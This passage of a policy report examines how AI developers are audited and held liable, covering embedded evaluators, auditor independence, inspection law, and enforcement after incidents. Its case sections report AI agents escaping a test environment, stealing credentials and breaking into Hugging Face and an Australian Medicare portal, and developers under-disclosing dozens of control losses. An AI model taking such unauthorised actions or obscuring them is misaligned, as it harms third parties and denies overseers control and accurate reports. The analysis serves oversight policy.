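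Anthropic then gave six METR researchers much stronger terms. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

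Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company, because "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The OCC had more than ten times as many people at JPMorgan, which supports his view. But six people with free access and the right to publish can still find out a lot if they choose their questions well.

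OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions.
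- Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish findings.

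This work is useful, but the assessors have much less access than an employee. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve the company before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR story carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

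The rules on publication are more mixed. Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't let OpenAI demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the ones the public knows least about. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

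Even Anthropic's stronger version depends on the company's continued consent. METR could publish an alarming finding, but it couldn't stop Anthropic from releasing the model or ending the arrangement.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models by qualified third parties. The Decoder reports that he also wanted a government agency that could block dangerous models, citing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an example. But the FAA is also responsible for the best-known recent failure of delegated safety checks.

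Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them.

In its September 2020 final report on the aircraft, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot found the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

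IVOs would avoid part of this problem, because their staff would not work for the developer and Commerce would get their reports at the same time as the company. An engineer who found something alarming could report it without going through the developer's managers. But the developer would still choose the IVO, and could presumably replace it when the contract ended.

The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. The agency had a few dozen people to oversee a Boeing certification unit of about 1,500. Commerce could be in a similar position if it had many IVO reports but nobody able to repeat the tests. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce demand extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, but an IVO would carry those out too. The European Commission, by contrast, has the right to evaluate a model itself.

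After the crashes, Congress still let the FAA delegate work to companies' employees, but gave it more control over who was chosen and prohibited the companies from interfering with them. The same approach seems right for AI. Private auditors can do most of the work if the government chooses or approves them, protects them from interference and regularly checks a sample of their work.

### When the company pays its auditor

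An auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to go easy on it. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic raises a similar concern, whatever the quality of its work.

Licensing gives the auditor something to lose, but only if the government is willing to revoke a licence, which would be difficult if just two or three firms could do the job. The FRONTIER Act requires an annual report on the number of IVOs and their independence, so Congress would at least know if the market was too small.

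Rotation limits how familiar an auditor and a client can become. After Enron, Congress required the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for IVOs, though Commerce might add one. Rotating the whole firm would be stronger, but a new firm might need months to understand a developer's systems.

The best evidence supports having the state assign the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a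 factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from assignment alone. Rechecking a smoke measurement is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. But a developer could pay a fee to the government, which would choose and pay the auditor. American banks and nuclear plants already fund most of their supervision in roughly this way, and they don't choose their inspectors.

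METR avoids the problem differently. According to its *Featured Research*, it refuses payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access and computing credits. In August it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months. Outside funding removes the pressure to please a paying client, but METR still depends on companies for future access.

### Would inspectors need a warrant?

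The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, so officials usually need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter the private parts of a workplace.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let in a federal workplace-safety inspector. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but it made this kind of warrant fairly easy to get. Unlike police seeking a warrant in a criminal case, an inspector doesn't have to suspect a violation and can instead show that a neutral inspection plan selected the business. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner first.

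"Closely regulated" industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court allowed this because New York's law met three conditions. The state had a substantial interest in regulating junkyards, surprise inspections were necessary to serve that interest, and the law told owners what to expect while limiting the time, place and scope of a search.

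The Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand. Its reason was that a hotel that refused could be punished before any neutral person had considered its objection. The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It held that hotels were not a fifth, even though they needed licences and had to follow many other rules.

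Frontier AI probably wouldn't qualify today, since no federal law regulates it closely. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with Commerce and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but that sounds more like the rules for hotels than the rules for mines. The government's best argument would be the danger posed by the models. In *Patel*, the Court said that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and after this summer a developer would find it much harder to claim that about its models. A law with licences, regular inspections and clear limits on what inspectors may search would be easier to defend than a right to see everything at any time.

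Using private auditors might not avoid the Fourth Amendment issue. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A developer could argue that an IVO the law requires it to admit is also working for the government. The developer could refuse a demand for records and make its case when the attorney general sued, but it would risk fines of up to $1 million a day in the meantime. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the developer a quick hearing before the fines start.

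A warrant requirement would not hinder most inspections much. Inspectors based at a company would normally be there under a licence or with the company's consent. If the company shut them out, they could ask a judge for a warrant that day. The greater danger is that someone might delete the logs during the legal dispute. In *Patel*, the Court suggested that police could guard a hotel's records until a hearing if they reasonably suspected tampering. A law on frontier AI could similarly require developers to preserve their logs and saved models from the moment an inspector asks for them.

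## What can police and prosecutors do?

Police can search a developer's offices without its consent, but a judge will grant a criminal search warrant only if there is already good reason to suspect a crime. The Trump administration thinks existing laws are mostly enough for AI. The president argues that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *National intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). Asianet Newsable reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC on 30 September that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, can address the harms of AI.

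Clayton knows enforcement well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission and leading the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. Under its charter, his task force is to find ways to strengthen the federal response within agencies' existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

Two cases from June and July 2026 show how far existing law reaches. In both, AI agents broke into other people's computers although no human had told them to.

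### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis, dates the models' escape from the test environment to 9 July and their break-in at Hugging Face to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions by the intruders. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers on 21 July.

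Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go beyond what the company's August report described.

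Several authorities opened inquiries into OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had broken state consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Senator Josh Hawley had begun his own inquiry by 10 September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). California announced a formal investigation that month and then a subpoena (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

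In November California filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI of testing risky models in an unsafe environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that cites NBC News.

All of these are civil or political proceedings. Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

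### Whose access, whose permission and whose intent?

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its most basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet, so a prosecutor in the Hugging Face case would mainly have to prove access, lack of authorisation and intent.

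The agents accessed Hugging Face, but the Act applies only to people, companies and other legal entities. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that OpenAI, or someone who works there, accessed Hugging Face through the agents. This is easy to show when a criminal uses a hacking program against a bank, because the program is just a tool. OpenAI, however, could reply that it had directed the agents at a closed test.

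Under the usual rule, a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for its benefit, but this doesn't solve the problem of AI agents. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor, who points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently for now.

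Lack of authorisation is the easiest element to prove. OpenAI could permit its agents to attack the computers in its own test, but only Hugging Face could permit them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The site lets anyone download public models, so an ordinary visit by an agent would have been authorised. However, a lawsuit described in National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) alleges that these agents stole credentials and took control of key internal systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being. That doesn't make the access lawful, and prosecutors could bring charges without his agreement, though they would want his company's records.

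Intent is the hardest element to prove. Mondaq suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's provision on recklessly causing damage could apply to a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving the model an outside connection. But that provision still requires the access itself to be intentional, so the prosecutor would have to show that someone meant the agents to enter a computer they had no right to enter.

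Ryan Calo, another law professor, told The Straits Times that a criminal case would probably fail. He said a company would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur" and build or prompt the system anyway. That is a stricter test than the usual criminal-law definition of recklessness, which is consciously ignoring a serious risk. Even under the usual definition, the prosecutor would need to know what OpenAI's staff believed before 9 July. The probing in May would help the prosecution only if someone at the company had noticed it and understood what it meant. OpenAI has said that, in hindsight, "some early signals" should have led to an earlier response, but that sounds more like an admission of carelessness than of a crime.

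The next case should be easier, because developers can no longer claim that such an escape was unimaginable. Calo makes this point about civil suits, where a plaintiff often has to show that the harm was foreseeable, but it also applies to recklessness. Foreseeability would still not make an accident count as intentional access.

### Suing is easier than prosecuting

A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a plaintiff in a civil case only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A plaintiff suing for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm, but doesn't have to prove intent.

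The CFAA also lets victims sue, which Mondaq describes as a possible route. However, the same subsection rules out claims for negligent software design, and a victim must show a violation of the Act. A victim who thinks OpenAI was careless would therefore do better to sue under state law.

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's hacking law covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes it to be accessed, which fits an AI agent better than the federal wording does. LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars defendants from avoiding a claim by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", according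 to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

That law removes a defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST may also struggle to show that it has a right to sue, because the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Florida's attorney general has sued to bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted by National Law Review. If he won, one court would have imposed a kind of licensing on a company that operates worldwide. The court would have no technical staff to decide which guardrails are good enough, so it would probably have to appoint an expert or accept the parties' proposals.

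### The Medicare portal

The other case began during an internal evaluation, when OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and got into files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the internal model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

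| Date in 2026 (Australia) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency |
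| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard of the breach by this date |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |
| October | Members of a parliamentary inquiry question OpenAI |
| Early November | Federal police say they have not opened an investigation |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery one day earlier, to 11 August. OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts" between the discovery and its email, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

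The damage was small. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The agent also left a small test file on the server. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said its contacts with three other Australian sites were normal visits to public information. OpenAI's first email also said the agent had not accessed credentials, but *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, a later account by Edison, lists credentials among the data the agent retrieved. If the later account is right, the authorities' first description of the breach came from the company responsible for it and was wrong on a point that matters for security.

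The Australian government set up a taskforce in September to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. Some weeks later the federal police told parliament that they had "not received a formal report of crime" and saw no need for further action at that stage (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The police were apparently waiting for a formal report, even though the victim was a government agency and the prime minister had described the breach on television.

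HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, which is a stronger claim than the police made. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, and conduct that "substantially contributes" to the access counts as causing it. The person must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors can also prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, which American law generally doesn't allow. A case against OpenAI would still have been hard to win, because nobody at the company seems to have known about the access until August. But no court has ruled on it, and no police force has looked for the evidence.

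### Who finds out?

Hacking victims usually discover the crime and call the police, but in several of this year's cases the victim noticed nothing. Mondaq reports that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them. Australia's government systems also missed the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese asked investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

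Developers don't always know when their AI has caused an incident either. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees did not at first realise its AI was responsible for the incident at RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

Even when a developer knows about an incident, it may disclose little. California's suit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, and that it had made only 27 of those incidents public (SGGP). Some of the others may have been trivial, but the state learned the higher number only through an investigation, which it started because Hugging Face had gone public.

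OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. They acknowledged that reporting is currently up to them, according to Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Compulsory reporting would have helped only partly with the Medicare breach. The email came 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI recorded the incident on 12 August. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have required the email by 15 August, 26 days earlier. Only better monitoring, at OpenAI or at Services Australia, could have shortened the 54 days before the incident was recorded.

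A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, especially if the report could be used as evidence against it. The Australian review therefore recommends exploring protections for disclosures, modelled on the country's "limited use" rules for cyberattacks (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*). Those rules restrict how agencies may use what a company tells them, but don't stop the police from collecting the same facts in another way. This seems a sensible compromise. An American company could not rely on the constitutional right against self-incrimination, which the Supreme Court has long held belongs to individuals and not to corporations. Congress could require a developer to report an incident and let prosecutors use the report, but the developer's engineers could still refuse to testify against themselves.

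### Why criminal law comes late

Criminal law usually punishes harm that has already happened. Prosecutors can charge an attempt or a conspiracy before anyone gets hurt, but both require intent to commit the crime. A developer that merely runs unsafe tests has no such intent, so prosecutors usually have nothing to charge until a model does damage. American and Australian police also have no routine way to learn about the tests, whereas China's police receive a safety assessment when a chatbot launches.

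Police can get warrants to delete software from other people's computers, which could help once copies of a model are running outside its developer's control. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted Chinese spying software from about 4,200 American computers, with court warrants and help from the French authorities. Investigators could presumably use similar warrants to delete a model from machines whose owners didn't know they were running it, which a stop order addressed to the developer couldn't reach. But the FBI would have to know where the copies were, and a program that resists removal may be harder to delete than the spying software was.

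Serious crimes also generally require a culpable person, and responsibility inside a large company is often divided among too many people to find one. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator, and the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion in 2021. The only individual they charged was a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The Justice Department dropped the case against the company in 2025 in return for further payments and promises.

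An AI case might divide the blame even further. One engineer sets up the test environment, another turns down the safeguards, a manager approves the schedule and a model chooses the target. Each person could truthfully say they hadn't expected an attack on Hugging Face.

### Criminal and civil liability in the pending bills

The proposals mostly deal with this problem by punishing something that is easier to prove than the intent to hack.

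| Proposal | Liability | Could it have applied to the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Criminal, reportedly with up to 20 years in prison | Only if the models or their training had fallen under the ban or the pause |
| FRONTIER Act | Criminal, for wilfully defying an emergency order | No, because there was no order to defy |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Criminal, including for individual employees | Perhaps, because OpenAI had turned down safeguards |
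| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil claims against operators and developers of AI agents | Probably |
| CLAIM Act | Civil claims against operators and developers of AI agents | Probably |
| Australian "failure to prevent" offence (under consideration) | Criminal, for the company | Yes, if OpenAI had failed to take reasonable steps |

The FRONTIER Act's offence is the narrowest and the easiest to prove. The developer has received a written order, so a prosecutor only needs to show that it understood the order and ignored it. The penalty mainly enforces emergency orders and has no effect on a developer that causes harm before the government acts.

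The long prison sentence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would frighten executives more, but American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't say clearly what it forbids, and defence lawyers would have many ways to challenge the sponsors' broad definition of superintelligence. Prosecutors might prefer to charge a company with breaking the pause, because that charge depends on training compute, which investigators can calculate from records.

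Representative Ro Khanna's bill would make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, and would penalise employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring, who cite news reports. The first offence would rarely matter, since anyone who deliberately killed that many people would already be guilty of murder. The rule on safeguards could affect everyday work, because testers disable safeguards on purpose to find out what a model can do. METR, for example, examined a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards removed. Without an exemption for controlled testing, the bill could deter people from doing this work.

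The two civil bills would help victims most directly. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Representative Lori Trahan wrote the CLAIM Act. According to Mills, the senators' bill would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". This could settle the argument over whose access it was, but how much it helps victims would depend largely on whether they still had to show that the operator meant the agent to break in.

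Civil claims also need a victim who wants to sue. Hugging Face declined to, and Nvidia, which has since bought it, sells large numbers of chips to AI developers. Services Australia suffered almost no loss that a court could measure in money. A public enforcer is more useful in such cases because it can act even when the victim has no reason to sue.

Australia's possible offence seems the best fit for an accident like these. It would apply to a company whose model does harm that the company had not taken what the review calls "reasonable steps" to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that an employee intended the break-in. The idea comes from bribery law. Since July 2011, a British company has committed an offence if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Australia adopted a similar rule for foreign bribery in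 2024. Companies know fairly well what anti-bribery procedures look like, but specialists still disagree about how to contain a capable agent, so a regulator would have to set standards first. Otherwise, juries would decide after each accident what had been reasonable.

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough" (Bot Mutiny). He is probably right about fines of a few million dollars. But personal liability would again require prosecutors to prove what a particular executive knew, which the failure-to-prevent offence would avoid. The Australian government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027 and has only agreed to consider the criminal part.

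### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is the most important federal civil enforcer in the United States. On 30 September, a senior official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over potential dangers to consumers, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The inquiry has apparently not led to a public complaint or settlement, but little can be inferred from that because FTC investigations are normally confidential and often take more than a year.

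The FTC can demand documents and testimony without suspecting a crime, to find out whether a company has used "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. People whose data was on Hugging Face could hardly have protected themselves against OpenAI's agents, but the FTC would have to show that their injury was substantial. Deception might be easier to prove if a developer had told customers that its testing was safe while knowing about dozens of escapes.

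The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can get an order that forbids the practice and requires a safety programme. The company then owes more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Such orders often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. A settlement with OpenAI could therefore give the government continuing supervision of one developer without a new law, which is probably the best evidence for Clayton's position. But this supervision would take a long time to arrive, cover only the companies that signed, and depend on an agency whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the president's task force.

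### What investigators would need

Police and prosecutors first need an agent's logs, which show what it did and who at the company saw it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, the records of 19 June would have been gone by 19 July, more than three weeks before the company recorded the breach. US law punishes destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation with up to 20 years in prison, but routine deletion by a company that suspects nothing isn't a crime. A law on frontier AI could require developers to keep agents' logs for a fixed period, such as a year.

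Someone then has to read the logs. After the Hugging Face attack, the people METR sent to OpenAI relied on AI agents to do this, and the agents were often wrong or overconfident. A detective would face the same volume of logs, and a defence lawyer would ask whether any AI summary of them was accurate. Investigators would probably need their own tools for searching the logs, and people who can check each important finding against the original record.

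The FBI has skilled cyber investigators, but they are busy. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, according to its April 2025 report. In October 2025, Senator Mark Warner released FBI figures showing that nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents were working on immigration enforcement. Both figures suggest that an investigation of a frontier developer would have to compete for staff, though neither measures whether the FBI could carry one out. The Justice Department's new AI task force might help, but its founding memorandum is mainly about criminals and foreign states.

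Australia has a similar problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who will investigate serious AI incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people were in the plan.

The evidence also needs unusual protection. An investigator might have to hold a model's weights, or working attack tools that its agents wrote, and a thief could do more damage with these than the original incident did. The police would have to keep the files on isolated machines, record who had access and be able to prove that nobody had altered them. The same model can act differently on the same task, so running it again wouldn't necessarily reproduce what happened.

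Foreign police face an extra obstacle when the suspect is American. Under an agreement in force since 2024, Australian police can demand some electronic data directly from American technology companies, but their orders cannot target Americans, including American companies. The agreement also covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access has a maximum of two. If the Australian police had opened a case, they would therefore have needed OpenAI's consent or a formal request through the US government. In 2013, a White House review group found that such requests took about ten months on average.

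The EU has a better system among its own members. Since August 2026, an authority in one EU country has been able to order certain online service providers in another to hand over electronic evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules were designed for evidence about a service's users, so they may not cover a developer's internal test logs. Europol, the EU's police agency, can analyse data and coordinate national forces but can't arrest anyone. In its April 2025 security strategy, the European Commission estimated that about 85% of criminal investigations depend on digital information, and promised Europol a stronger mandate.

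Investigators would also need experts who are independent of the suspect. Most people who understand frontier models well work for a developer, used to, or depend on one for access. The obvious alternative is government testers, such as the specialists at CAISI. US prosecutors may share secret grand jury material with government staff who assist them, and those staff could include CAISI's specialists. But developers let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and they might show it less if its staff could later help to prosecute them. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers to give CAISI access, or by giving the Justice Department its own technical experts.

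## What staff and money would a supervising agency need?

CAISI probably has a few dozen staff, so its specialists could hardly both help prosecutors and review every new model. The other bodies that could do this work, or serve as an example, are the NSA, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Power over developers | Record of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
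| CAISI | Less than a third of the UK institute's | About $15 million in 2026 | None | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| NSA | Secret | Secret | None | Nothing public |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | £66 million a year | None | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | €46.5 million in initial funding (2024) | Can demand documents, test models, restrict them and seek fines | No published evaluation under its new powers |

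Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's $15 million budget includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and estimates that the UK institute has almost six times as much money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the UK institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, apparently because it leaves out the loan.

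The AI Office's staff figure covers the whole office, including people who promote AI research and its use in industry. The office planned to pay outsiders for some of its testing. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

The NSA is far larger than the other three. A leaked document showed that it requested $10.8 billion for 2013, about a thousand times CAISI's current appropriation. The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023, but outsiders can't tell how many of its staff could test a frontier model for anything other than hacking.

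The testing records are hard to compare, because one evaluation may cover a single danger and another a dozen. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But Transformer points out that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately. The administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June.

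### Departures at CAISI

CAISI had three heads in four months this year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started as director. It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

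Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher, also left in the summer. In October the administration was planning to move three more senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. The administration had also changed the center's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's vocabulary.

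Losing six senior people would have little effect on the NSA's work but would probably hurt a team of a few dozen, especially if they were the ones who knew how earlier tests were done. The White House move also affects the center's independence, but it would be a practical problem even if nobody interfered with the results.

### An office created in one line

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security". The U.S. House of Representatives text creates this office only in a one-line definition, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The bill authorises no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and never mentions CAISI. The Under Secretary could charge fees only to cover a narrow set of costs.

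The duties are much longer. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue three sets of regulations:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks
- rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, the private auditors
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties

The Under Secretary would also have to license the auditors, review incident reports and advise the Secretary on emergency orders.

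The bill requires the ordinary federal procedure for regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and considers them before issuing the final rule. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 regulations and found that they took about four years on average to complete.

If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, the three sets of rules would be due on 31 July. If the Secretary took 60 days to find an Under Secretary, that person would start on 2 April with 120 days left. A 60-day comment period would leave 60 days to hire staff, write three drafts, read the comments and finish the rules. Commerce could borrow people from CAISI, but they would then have less time to test models. The rules would probably be late or rely heavily on drafts from the companies they cover.

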